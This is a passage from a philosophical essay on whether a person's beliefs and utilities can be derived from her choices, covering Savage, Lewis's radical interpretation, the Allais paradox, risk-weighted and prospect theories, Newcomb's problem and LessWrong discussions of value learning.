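vₛ(x) = (pₛ / qₛ) × uₛ(x) + cₛ

where cₛ is any constant. The expected utility of an option that yields xₛ in state s is then

Σ qₛvₛ(xₛ) = Σ pₛuₛ(xₛ) + Σ qₛcₛ

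The last sum is the same for every option, so the ranking does not change. Her choices reveal how much each state counts for her, but that weight combines how likely she thinks the state is with how much is at stake for her in it. No choice could refute the convention that constant acts have constant utility, but according to *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, probabilities in Savage's framework are unique only under that convention.

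The homeowner's case is ambiguous in the same way. In the original example, she estimated the risk of a fire at 1 in 500. Another observer can say that she knows the true risk, 1 in 2,000, and that a fire matters four times as much to her. On his account, being insured after a fire is worth 600 to her instead of 900, and being uninsured is worth −3,000 instead of 0, while the utilities without a fire fall slightly, to about 997.5 with insurance and 998.5 without. Buying the policy beats not buying it by about 0.8 on both accounts, and both imply the same choice about every other policy anyone could offer her. Ramsey's method appeared to show which account was right only because it relied on the assumption that prizes keep their utility whether or not there is a fire.

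The adviser wants to use the true risk when he chooses for her, so he needs to know whether she overestimates the risk or dreads the loss. Even if he knew all her choices, he could no more work this out than he could from her single purchase. The ambiguity would not matter if he only wanted to choose as she would.

Economists have tried to remove the ambiguity by adding data. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, 1983) adds the preferences a person would have if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities, and requires her actual preferences to be consistent with them. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* points out that this system does not guarantee a unique answer, because it relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability. It defends another system that does guarantee one. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent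 preferences* (2016) adds preferences over lotteries that determine the state as well as the prize. The homeowner might compare a chance of a fire with full compensation to a chance of no fire but a large bill.

Her answers to such questions would help the adviser a great deal. But no insurer can sell her a 10% chance of a fire, so he would have to ask her to imagine the lotteries and trust what she says. The derivation thesis permits this, since it allows any facts about a person as data, but it means the adviser can't rely on choices alone. The theorem in the 2016 paper also needs an axiom that her preferences over these lotteries agree with her preferences over acts within any one state. A supporter of the thesis has to explain why her imagined preferences should meet that condition and, if they do not, which of her preferences are the real ones.

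### From choices to preferences

The theorems begin with a person's preferences, which the observer has so far read off her choices. Nobody faces more than a tiny fraction of the necessary choices, so he has to rely on what she *would* choose. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that offering people choices can change what they believe. Suppose someone wants peace in Syria and wants to be able to play the piano. Ramsey's method may require her to choose between peace in Syria and a gamble that brings peace if the number of stars is even and piano skills if it is odd. If she seriously believed she had this choice, her beliefs about the world would be very different from her present ones.

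Elliott develops this into an argument against ever inferring preferences from hypothetical choices. Imagine that someone has a hundred options and takes the one she likes best. To find out how she ranks the 83rd and the 84th, an observer asks what she would do if they were the only two. If her beliefs stayed the same, she would presumably still choose her favourite. So she must have learned that the other 98 options are gone, and in many cases this would require events so strange that her other beliefs would change too. Her choice would then reveal what she prefers given those new beliefs, which may differ from what she prefers now.

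Elliott accepts that the inference is plausible when only a few options are removed. An observer can probably learn how the homeowner ranks two insurance policies by imagining that the company has withdrawn a third. But the theorems require the homeowner to rank a vast range of options, including many that no company will ever offer.

Some comparisons are impossible even in imagination. *Risk*, a later chapter of the same textbook, discusses a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright, because the toss is fair. For her, "Abbie gets the treat without any lottery" is a different outcome from "Abbie wins the treat". Measuring the utility of the first outcome by von Neumann's method would require a lottery with that outcome as a prize, which is impossible because the outcome includes there being no lottery.

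Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey avoid this problem by replacing preferences among lotteries with preferences among propositions, such as "one of the two children gets the treat directly". But these preferences are even further from anything the mother could choose. Their theorem also does not yield a unique pair of beliefs and utilities unless her utilities are unbounded.

### Does decision theory presuppose what it is meant to find?

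One LessWrong commenter raised the more basic objection that a physical description of the world contains no preferences, wants or utility functions. Decision theory always assumes something of the kind, so we can use it to work out how a decision maker should decide, but not to identify the decisions in a world described only by physics. The commenter thought more advanced theories, about how agents should modify themselves, would not help, because they make the same assumption.

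Someone replied that we can already get from a utility function to a physical object by programming a machine to maximise the function and then describing the machine in full. In principle, we could therefore go backwards by comparing a given object with every possible implementation of every possible utility function. This reply depends heavily on what counts as an implementation. A programmer can say which of a machine's circuits store its goals because she designed them, but nobody designed the homeowner's brain. That brain may well contain facts that the homeowner's choices do not reveal, but we would still need a rule for deciding which of those facts make it an implementation of "dreads fire" and not of "overestimates the risk".

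Another reply gave the example of a thermostat, whose behaviour closely matches a function that compares the actual temperature with a desired one. It therefore hardly seems a matter of opinion what the thermostat is "for". More generally, a system has a preference if a function that optimises for some preferred state closely approximates the system's physics. This is more promising because it provides the missing rule and gives decision theory a role in it.

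But a description can fit someone's behaviour without being true of her. One premise in the textbook's version of von Neumann's argument is that the function constructed from a person's preferences is her true utility function. The theorem does not establish this. Easwaran (2014) likewise argues in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that nothing in the theorems indicates that the constructed probabilities must match the person's actual degrees of belief. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) had already criticised the assumption that the two match. They also observe that we first have to make sense of degrees of belief and utilities, whether we use decision theory to predict behaviour or to give advice.

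*Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (Zynda) shows that the preferences in these theorems are also compatible with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we assume the expected utility framework. For example, if we replace each of a person's probabilities p with a degree of belief b = p², and suppose that she weights each utility by √b, which equals p, she makes exactly the same choices. But her degrees of belief in heads and in tails for a fair coin are now ¼ each, which add up to only ½.

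The squared probabilities, b, seem to be the same beliefs in a different notation, much as 50°F is the same temperature as 10°C. But the two accounts of the homeowner cannot differ only in notation, since they give her adviser opposite reasons for action. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* builds on Zynda's point and offers an account of when two representations differ only in notation. It concludes that some representations that determine the same preferences are not psychologically equivalent.

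### The interpretivist reply

Ramsey, Donald Davidson and David Lewis offer an answer to both objections. On their view, a person's beliefs and desires are whatever makes the best sense of her as a roughly rational agent, so decision theory is part of what it means to have a preference.

Ramsey proposed defining someone's degrees of belief and utilities as the ones that make sense of her preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, Davidson compared preference to length. If "longer than" were not transitive, we would not know what it meant to measure length with a number, so we have to interpret the phrase in a way that makes it transitive. He thought the same holds for "preferred to". An observer who finds what looks like a cycle in someone's preferences therefore has some reason to suspect that he has misdescribed her options.

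Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, applies the idea to a man called Karl. We know every physical fact about Karl, including how he would behave in other circumstances, but nothing about his mind. Lewis asks how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. His answer includes the Rationalization Principle, under which we should assign Karl beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does. Given those beliefs and desires, what his body does at any moment should have the highest expected utility among the alternatives. Behaviour here means raw movement, such as Karl's fingers moving along a certain path. It excludes his signing a cheque, because calling the movement "signing" would already attribute intentions to him.

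The presupposition objection is much weaker on Lewis's view. He holds that fitting decision theory well enough is part of what makes a physical state a preference, so he does not have to find preferences in the physics before applying the theory. He calls decision theory "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". The worry that someone only behaves *as if* she had certain utilities also becomes harder to state, since on this view there is no fact about her utilities beyond what the best interpretation assigns her.

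This works only if there is a best interpretation. Lewis accepts that there may be none when no interpretation satisfies all the principles and several compromises are equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he denies that two very different interpretations could both satisfy all the principles. If someone proved that they could, he writes, that would show that we had not yet found all the principles. He calls this a credo and gives no argument for it.

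Rationality alone does allow very different interpretations. Elliott reconstructs an argument that Lewis published in 1983, with the following numbers. Imagine three possible worlds that differ only in ways that Karl can neither affect nor detect. In one interpretation, he gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and values them at 3, 6 and 9. In another, both lists run the other way, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and values of 9, 6 and 3. The average value of the three worlds, weighted by their probabilities, is the same:

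(0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9) / 0.6 = (0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 3) / 0.6 = 7

None of Karl's actions or experiences distinguishes these worlds, so the two interpretations predict the same behaviour whatever evidence he receives. But they differ on which world he thinks most likely and which he would most like to live in. Someone acting for Karl who *could* choose among the three worlds would bring about the third world under the first interpretation and the first world under the second.

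### What Lewis adds to rationality

To remedy this, Lewis adds further principles. Four of them deal mainly with language, and link what Karl says to what he believes and means. The Principle of Charity matters most for extracting preferences. In its simplest version, we should interpret Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire. Lewis admits that "ought" here reflects the interpreter's opinion, and asks whether relying on an opinion we don't hold would be any better.

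He prefers a version that makes allowances for Karl's circumstances. A single method of learning from evidence should lead to roughly our beliefs, given our experiences, and to roughly Karl's beliefs, given his. Likewise, a single set of basic values should produce roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's when combined with his. The match need only be rough because upbringing can also affect basic values, such as whether someone likes raw eel.

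This principle can help the adviser use the homeowner's history to decide between two interpretations that fit her choices equally well. If she has read the fire statistics, ordinary learning from evidence would have led her to estimate the risk at about 1 in 2,000, so her purchase suggests dread. If she has never seen any statistics but has watched two neighbours' houses burn down, it is more charitable to suppose that she overestimates the risk.

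Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, adds that an interpretation should suit Karl's kind as a whole, not just Karl. He compares Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. If a hardware state stores a particular number in working calculators of that model, it stores the same number in the faulty one, even if the faulty one then does something unusual with it. Similarly, if the homeowner is in a brain state that amounts to dread of fire in most people, she dreads fire even if she behaves unusually. The adviser could then use facts about her brain, but what she wants would depend partly on what goes on in other people. Lewis also concedes that it may be unclear which group counts as her kind, and that her desires may then be partly indeterminate.

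Of these additions, the rule about learning from evidence has a fair claim to count as decision theory. Many decision theorists already include an account of how beliefs should change, and one could extend that account to cover which beliefs are reasonable to begin with. Charity about desires has a much weaker claim. Suppose the homeowner consistently prefers her house burned down to standing. Orthodox decision theory allows that preference, but a charitable interpreter would look for another explanation of what she does. So charity about desires is a normative assumption, which the strict version of the derivation thesis excludes.

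A supporter of the thesis could argue that charity and decision theory belong to one common-sense theory of persons and call the whole theory "decision theory", but this would not make two interpreters agree if they disagreed about what is worth wanting. Lewis's preferred version of charity reduces the problem because it requires only that interpreters share some basic values with the person, and most people may share enough for their disagreements to be small. Elliott, who thinks Lewis's approach is broadly right, says Lewis offered little argument that such principles narrow the interpretations down far enough, and said little about what exactly they require.

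If the homeowner's history does not settle the matter, her adviser has to rely on his own view of what is reasonable to want. An adviser who cares little for possessions will find it more charitable to assume that she misjudged the risk, and will let the policy lapse. One who has lost his own home to a fire may think her dread is reasonable and renew the policy.

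## Which decision theory does the extracting

Lewis's interpreter looks for beliefs and desires that give Karl's behaviour the highest expected utility. But expected utility theory has rivals, and an interpreter who used one of them could infer different utilities from the same behaviour. So to derive someone's preferences from decision theory, we first have to choose which decision theory to use.

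### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to expected utility theory in 1953. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss Savage's version of it, in which the prizes depend on a draw from a hundred lottery tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
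| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

People choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. Many prefer Gamble 1, which makes them rich for certain, and Gamble 4, which offers a much larger prize for a slightly smaller chance of winning. No utilities for the three sums of money fit both preferences. Let $0 have utility 0, $500,000 utility *m* and $2,500,000 utility *h*. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires

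m > 0.1h + 0.89m, or 0.11m > 0.1h

while preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires 0.1h > 0.11m.

Savage himself preferred Gambles 1 and 4 at first. He then noticed that the gambles in each pair differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and concluded that he had corrected an error. But keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 would have been just as consistent. An observer correcting Savage's choices for him could not have used the theory to decide which one was the error, and that decision affects the utilities. $2,500,000 is worth less than 1.1 times as much to him as $500,000 if Gamble 4 was the error, and more than 1.1 times as much if Gamble 1 was.

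Some philosophers deny that there is any error to correct. Someone who wins nothing with Gamble 2 has passed up a certain fortune, which isn't true of someone who wins nothing with Gamble 4, so the two outcomes may have different utilities. If *m* is 10, *h* is 12 and an ordinary $0 is 0, both preferences make sense as long as $0 after passing up a certain fortune is worth less than −10. This difference may matter even to people who will never feel regret. *Risk* describes people who face these choices near the end of their lives, with the draw to take place after their deaths and the money to go to their children. They may still care about having taken a risk when they could have had certainty.

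Redescribing outcomes this way saves expected utility theory, but critics worry that it makes the theory trivial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). It also complicates extraction, because the interpreter has to decide which differences between outcomes a person cares about before he can measure how much she cares.

### Theories that give worse outcomes more weight

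Another response is to change the theory. The Encyclopedia entry compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between no cups and two. One cannot tolerate more than one cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first, but cares a great deal about having at least one. Under expected utility theory, an observer who looks only at the number of cups has to conclude that a second cup adds less utility than the first for both drinkers. The observer would therefore see no more reason to offer a second cup to one than to the other, even though only one of them would enjoy it.

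John Quiggin's anticipated utility theory (1982) and Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory (2013) can tell the two coffee drinkers apart. Both theories are rank-dependent, which means that the weight of an outcome depends on how it ranks among the possible outcomes of the option as well as on its probability. In Buchak's theory, each person has a risk function *r*, which runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls as the probability rises. Listing the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, the value of an option is

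u(x₁) + Σ r(probability of xᵢ or better) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁))

where the sum runs from the second-worst outcome to the best. The calculation starts from what the person is sure to get and adds each possible improvement, weighted by *r* of the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of it.

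The Allais preferences fit this theory. If the three sums have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p², then Gamble 1 is worth 1 and Gamble 2 is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1, or about 0.990. Gamble 3 is worth 0.11² × 1, or about 0.012, and Gamble 4 is worth 0.1² × 2, or 0.02. Gamble 1 therefore ranks above Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 above Gamble 3. With the same utilities, however, Gamble 2 has a higher expected utility than Gamble 1, 1.09 against 1. So an adviser who extracts someone's utilities with Buchak's theory and then advises her with expected utility theory will sometimes recommend a gamble she would have refused.

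Risk functions also provide a fourth explanation of why the homeowner bought insurance. She may know the true risk, have the utilities in the original table and have made no mistake, but give extra weight to the worst outcome. With r(p) = p³, buying the policy is worth about 998.9 to her and not buying it is worth about 998.5.

Buchak's theory has its own representation theorem. If a person's preferences satisfy the theory's axioms, those preferences determine the person's probabilities and risk function uniquely, and the person's utilities up to a change of scale. The theory uses weaker conditions in place of the axiom that Allais's choosers violate. So the argument from representation theorems, which seemed to favour extraction by expected utility theory, supports extraction by Buchak's theory equally well.

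A result by the economist Matthew Rabin suggests that the orthodox method gets cautious people's preferences wrong. Rabin proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich she was, must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so ordinary caution about small bets probably does not come from the utility of money alone.

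But critics argue that rank-dependent preferences lead to irrational plans. Take the person with utilities 0, 1 and 2 and r(p) = p², who has chosen Gamble 1. If she learns that the ticket is one of the first eleven, she will wish she had Gamble 2, since a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000 is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, against 1 for the certain $500,000. If the ticket is one of the others, the two gambles pay the same. Because she knows she would switch to Gamble 2 in the first case, she would turn down free information about the ticket. Defenders can reject the argument, for instance by disputing how she should plan, or accept that she would avoid the information and deny that this makes her irrational. Decision theorists have not agreed on which side is right.

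### One gamble, several utility functions

The difference between the theories is easiest to see with a single gamble. Someone says a 50% chance of $100, and otherwise nothing, is worth exactly $36 to her.

An observer who assumes expected utility theory concludes that she gets less and less utility from each extra dollar. If he gives $100 a utility of 1 and assumes that u(x) = (x/100)ᵃ, then

0.36ᵃ = 0.5, so a ≈ 0.68

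An observer who prefers a rank-dependent theory can instead assume that the person being observed values every dollar equally and gives a 50% chance of the better outcome a decision weight of r(0.5) = 0.36.

More gambles of the same kind may not help. If the risk function is r(p) = p^(1/a), or about p^1.47, both observers expect her to value "$100 with chance p, otherwise nothing" at 100 × p^1.47 dollars. For example, both expect her to value a one in four chance at about $13 and a three in four chance at about $65. Her answers would therefore give neither observer a reason to change his mind, however many such questions she answered.

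They disagree once the worse outcome is something other than nothing. Consider an even chance of $100 or $50:

| | Utility of $50 | Weight on the better outcome | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved utility | 0.625 | 0.5 | $73.60 |
| Rank-dependent theory | 0.5 | 0.36 | $68 |
| Rank-dependent theory, with the weighting removed as a mistake | 0.5 | 0.5 | $75 |

If someone offers her a sure $70 in place of this gamble, an adviser who thinks her utility is curved will decline, while one who accepts the rank-dependent description and respects her weights will take the money. At $74, both would take it, but a third adviser, who regards her weights as a mistake, would still keep the gamble.

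Asking her about this gamble would settle part of the dispute. If she values it at $68, curved utility does not describe her, unless the observer redescribes the outcomes. But her answer cannot show whether an adviser should value the gamble at $68 or $75 on her behalf, because both figures come from the same description of her. The choice between them depends on whether her weighting is an attitude the adviser should respect or a distortion he should remove.

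The observer could also read the weight as a belief. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that if we measure people's beliefs by their choices, decision weights are their degrees of belief, since they guide behaviour as beliefs do. The woman would then believe that her chance of winning is 36%, although she has heard that it is 50%. The textbook cites evidence that people's weights are closer to the stated probabilities when they have seen for themselves how often the events happen, which suggests that they sometimes fail to take in a number they have only heard. But if she pays $36 for a bet that wins $100 on heads, and $36 for the same bet on tails, her degrees of belief in the two add up to 0.72 instead of 1. The observer can keep her beliefs coherent only by treating the weight as something other than a belief.

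### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists also disagree about how an act's expected utility depends on its consequences. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes its theory as a family of models, partly because one can understand expected utility causally or evidentially.

The standard test case is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. He is right about 99% of the people who take one box and 99% of the people who take both.

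Evidential decision theorists calculate with the probability of each outcome given that she performs the act. If her utility is simply the amount of money, the expected utilities are

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000

so she should take one box. Causal decision theorists count only what her act would bring about. The million is already in the box or it isn't, so its probability, *q*, is the same whatever she does:

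- one box: q × 1,000,000
- both boxes: q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every value of *q*.

Suppose she takes one box. An evidential theorist can explain this by saying that she likes money and thinks the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. On causal decision theory, those attitudes would give her a reason to take both boxes, so a causal theorist has to say instead that she sees some value in leaving the $1,000 behind, believes her choice can affect what the predictor did yesterday, or has made a mistake.

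Further evidence can narrow this down. If she takes both boxes when a coin toss decides whether the million is there, she has no objection to the extra $1,000. If she also denies that anyone can affect the past, the causal theorist is left with a mistake. By then the two theorists may well agree about how much she values money. But they still disagree about whether her choice needs correcting, and they would disagree in the opposite direction about someone who trusts the predictor and takes both boxes. (Some LessWrong contributors defend taking one box on yet another ground, that her decision can control the prediction without causing it, which they call ambient control.)

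Few people will ever meet such a predictor, and the homeowner's adviser could ignore the puzzle, but some ordinary behaviour has a similar structure. Someone may vote because she thinks people like her will probably make the same decision, so her voting is a sign that many others will too. An evidential interpreter can explain her vote by her wish for her party to win. A causal interpreter who knows how unlikely a single vote is to matter will look for another motive, such as a sense of duty or pleasure in taking part, and may credit her with a desire she does not have.

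### Correcting measured utilities

An analyst can describe people with one theory and advise them with another, as the economists who use structural estimation do. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) propose a way to do this when, for example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's answers to an earlier survey.

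Decision analysts traditionally assume expected utility theory both when they measure utilities and when they calculate the best decision. Bleichrodt and colleagues argue that the measurements are biased because people violate the theory. One standard method, von Neumann's, compares a gamble with a certain outcome and varies the gamble's odds. Another fixes the gamble and varies the certain outcome. If people maximised expected utility, both methods would yield the same utilities, but the results differ systematically.

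For the descriptive part, the procedure relies on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, give losses more weight than equal gains, and use decision weights instead of probabilities. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the patient's choices between hypothetical gambles on states of health.
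2. Fit prospect theory to those choices, which yields his utilities, his decision weights and the extra weight he gives to losses.
3. Keep the utilities, but replace the decision weights with the actual probabilities and remove the extra weight on losses.
4. Choose the treatment with the highest expected utility.

In an experiment, the correction removed the discrepancies between the two measurement methods. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend it only when the analyst cannot resolve the inconsistencies by talking with the client.

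It is possible to separate utilities from weights without guessing the shape of either. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007), in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory*, describe a method by Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe that works however people weight probabilities. For example, an observer can look for the prize x₁ that makes someone indifferent between an even chance of x₁ or $0 and an even chance of $100 or $50. In a rank-dependent theory, this means that

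r(½) × (u(x₁) − u(100)) = (1 − r(½)) × (u(50) − u(0))

He then looks for the prize x₂ that makes her indifferent between an even chance of x₂ or $0 and an even chance of x₁ or $50. The right-hand side of the equation is the same as before, so the step in utility from x₁ to x₂ must equal the step from $100 to x₁, whatever r(½) is. The woman who values every dollar equally and has a weight of 0.36 would name about $189 for x₁ and about $278 for x₂. The observer can tell from the equal steps in dollars that her utility is not curved.

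So the descriptive half of the procedure is based on a real method of measurement. The experiment also supports it, since the two standard methods agree after the correction. But neither the measurement method nor the experiment shows that decision weights are mistakes.

A medical version of the earlier gamble shows how much the choice of decision theory matters. A patient once said that a 50% chance of living 100 months, with immediate death otherwise, was as good to him as 36 months for certain. His other answers fit a rank-dependent theory in which he values every month equally. The doctor must now choose between a drug that will give him exactly 36 months and an operation that will give him 100 months with a 45% chance and otherwise kill him.

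If 100 months has a utility of 1, the operation has a utility of 0.45. The uncorrected measurement gives 36 months a utility of 0.5, so the doctor should give him the drug. The corrected measurement gives 36 months a utility of only 0.36, so the doctor should operate. But the patient himself would have given a 45% chance a weight of about 0.31 and chosen the drug. The correction therefore leads the doctor to perform an operation that the patient would have refused and that gives him a 55% chance of dying at once.

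### The inner rational agent

To justify the operation, the doctor might say that the patient would have chosen it if he had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues argue that economists who talk like this imagine a rational agent inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts what it learns and does. These economists use psychology to explain how people depart from rational choice, but offer no psychological account of the reasoning that would produce rational choices without the shell. Infante and colleagues cite Kahneman's point that choices that fit the theory need explaining as much as choices that do not.

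They also ask where the error is. The patient would have made one if he had tried to calculate expected utilities and mistaken his decision weights for probabilities. But nobody supposes that people who make the Allais choices do this, since these people have just heard the probabilities and could repeat them if asked. Expected utility theory is a fair approximation to what people choose, but that doesn't mean it approximates how they reason.

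Infante and colleagues test the idea that better reasoning would reveal consistent preferences by imagining Joe, who takes cream cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front, and fruit when the fruit is. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much good the fruit would do. If these facts don't determine which is better overall, he too may feel drawn to whichever is at the front, and he makes no error in reasoning by taking it. If rationality required a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, and we would learn nothing about Joe from it.

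The argument does not apply to every supposed mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who chooses a complicated energy tariff and pays more for the same energy has probably made an error. Price ranks the tariffs independently of what goes on in the customer's mind. No similar objective ranking exists for cake and fruit, or for a guaranteed 36 months and a chance of 100.

Hausman, whose own account of preference was one of their targets, replied that most of these criticisms amount to two familiar ones, that undistorted preferences are hard to discover and that governments should respect people's choices even when they are mistaken. He called the method of Bleichrodt and colleagues question-begging, but he thought one can sometimes identify a person's real preference without imagining an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his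 occasional sugar binges, these facts are evidence that he prefers fruit. Hausman also suggested experiments that present the options without bias.

In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answer that Joe's regrets depend on his circumstances too. In front of the mirror, he thinks about his waistline and regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, he might regret having brought too little money to buy it. He values health, appearance, small pleasures and spontaneity, and balances them differently in different places. Asking him which place brings out his true self does not help, because his answer may also depend on where he is. Experiments can give conflicting results even when the questions are not obviously biased. People sometimes choose one of two options when asked to pick between them, but put a higher price on the other when asked to value them separately.

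Hausman's reply is still persuasive if Joe's regrets are consistent. If he wishes he had eaten fruit whether he is hungry or full, at home or in the cafeteria, an adviser has good evidence about what matters to him and doesn't need to assume a hidden reasoner. Infante and colleagues changed the example so that Joe's regrets show no such pattern. Which kind of Joe is more common is an empirical question. In either case, the evidence consists of facts about what Joe cares about and regrets, and the axioms of decision theory contribute little.

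A later paper, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends correcting preferences without relying on the inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together, and bases the correction on structural rationality. The doctor could then justify correcting the patient's answers on the grounds that they do not fit together and the doctor needs a set of preferences that do, without claiming that the patient contains a better reasoner. This is a more believable basis for correction, but Savage's example shows its limits, since a person whose attitudes conflict can usually make them coherent in more than one way.

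Infante and colleagues would allow the doctor to regularise the patient's answers, which means adjusting them to fit the model she wants to use. They compare this to an economist whose model gives every job seeker one home. He assigns some address to each person who has two homes or none, without claiming to have discovered where they really live. Regularising is honest and often useful, but anyone who does it can no longer claim that the extracted preferences were the patient's all along.

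### One correct theory and a reason to use it

A defender of the derivation thesis can reply to much of this that decision theory is unfinished. Savage and Buchak disagree, as do causal and evidential theorists, but a correct theory may still exist. If it does, the thesis refers to that theory, and two analysts who reach different utilities because they use different theories cannot both be fully competent. This reply is fair, but it makes the thesis a claim about a theory that nobody can yet identify.

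The defender would also need a reason to interpret imperfect people by the correct theory, though the need would be smaller if that theory were permissive. On Buchak's theory, the patient's answers may be perfectly rational, so the doctor could respect his weights and give him the drug without correcting them. But fewer choices count as mistakes on a more permissive theory, and some inconsistencies would remain on any plausible theory. In an experiment by Kahneman and two economists, students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked about selling it, while students who had to choose between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. Both groups would leave with either a mug or some money, so it is hard to see how both valuations could be right, and we can't tell from any theory of rational choice which one is wrong.

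If expected utility theory is correct, the doctor knows that the patient's answers contain an error but still has to find it. She could keep his statement that 36 months for certain is as good as an even chance of 100, which makes the utility of 36 months 0.5. Or she could keep the utilities estimated separately from his weights using prospect theory, which put the utility of 36 months at 0.36. A patient with either utility function could obey every axiom. Choosing between them is a small case of the general problem of separating goals from errors, and whether she gives him the drug or operates depends on that choice.

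## What counts as a decision, and what it is about

The doctor at least knew which events to interpret, because the patient had answered a series of questions about gambles. An observer who starts from a full physical description of the homeowner doesn't know this. Signing a form, sneezing and falling asleep are all just bodily movements in that description, so he has to work out which of them express what she wants. He also has to decide what she was choosing between, since the same signature can be a choice between two sums of money or between a calm year and a worried one.

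### Utility functions that fit anything

Some utility function fits any behaviour, as the Texas Sharpshooter function showed, so we can't exclude sneezes on the grounds that no utility function fits them. *Learning What to Value* (Daniel Dewey, 2011) claims that any agent can take the form of an "O-maximiser", an agent that maximises some utility function. One reader of Muehlhauser's post used this claim to conclude that navel gazing, rushing around in circles and burning money have utility functions too.

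Another reader answered this claim with the example of the mind whose preferences cycle among A, B and C, and noted that Dewey's draft gave no proof. The first reader replied that the example described the outcomes too coarsely. Someone who has just eaten a peanut butter sandwich may want jam next, and a function that gives each kind of sandwich a single number can't express that. So a utility function should take account of what the agent has experienced and what it now observes.

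The point is fair for sandwiches, but a function that takes account of everything that has happened so far is the Texas Sharpshooter function again. In another LessWrong discussion, a participant suggested that, as a last resort, one could say that a person strongly preferred to sneeze at 3:15:03 p.m. on October 8, 2011. A critic said that one might as well give a rock a utility of 1 for lying there and 0 for leaping into the air.

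The critic also denied that such a function is a utility function in von Neumann's sense, since it has only the values 0 and 1 and does not cover lotteries. The defender could repair this by giving a 30% chance of the sneeze a utility of 0.3. But the function would then imply that the person would try to make the sneeze more likely, and the sneeze is no evidence of that. A reader of Muehlhauser's post wanted to reserve the term "utility maximiser" for systems that respond correctly when only the probabilities of two options change, and an experiment can check whether a system does this.

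A participant who knew the subject from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, explained how a utility function helps predict behavior. A policy lists what a system does in every situation, and in general an observer can learn it only by watching the system in all of them. But some systems have a utility function over states of the world and take the action with the highest expected utility. An observer who has estimated that function from a few actions, and who knows what causes what, can predict what the system will do in situations he has never seen. If the homeowner bought insurance because she dreads fire, he can expect her to own smoke alarms and to blow out candles before bed. A function that rewards signing this form on this date would not help him predict either.

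The defender thought that an observer who favoured simple hypotheses would reject contrived functions anyway, because people mostly act for comprehensible purposes. That seems right about people, though the defender offered it as an informal observation and did not prove it. But favouring simple hypotheses doesn't stop the observer from attributing a goal to the rock, since "stay where you are" is about as simple as a goal can be, and the rock achieves it perfectly. So the observer needs a separate test for whether anything is deciding.

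### Goals in their decision-making role

A commenter proposed such a test under *How likely the AI that knows it's evil?*, a LessWrong post about whether an AI needs more than a human's understanding of what people want. The commenter guessed that the part goals play in decisions is a better guide to human goals than the words people use for them. Another participant took this to mean relying on revealed preferences, and pointed out that these conflict with most of our noble-sounding goals. A third imagined that everyone would complain loudly while having a wonderful time if an AI went by revealed preferences, and would proclaim a great success while being miserable if it went by stated ones.

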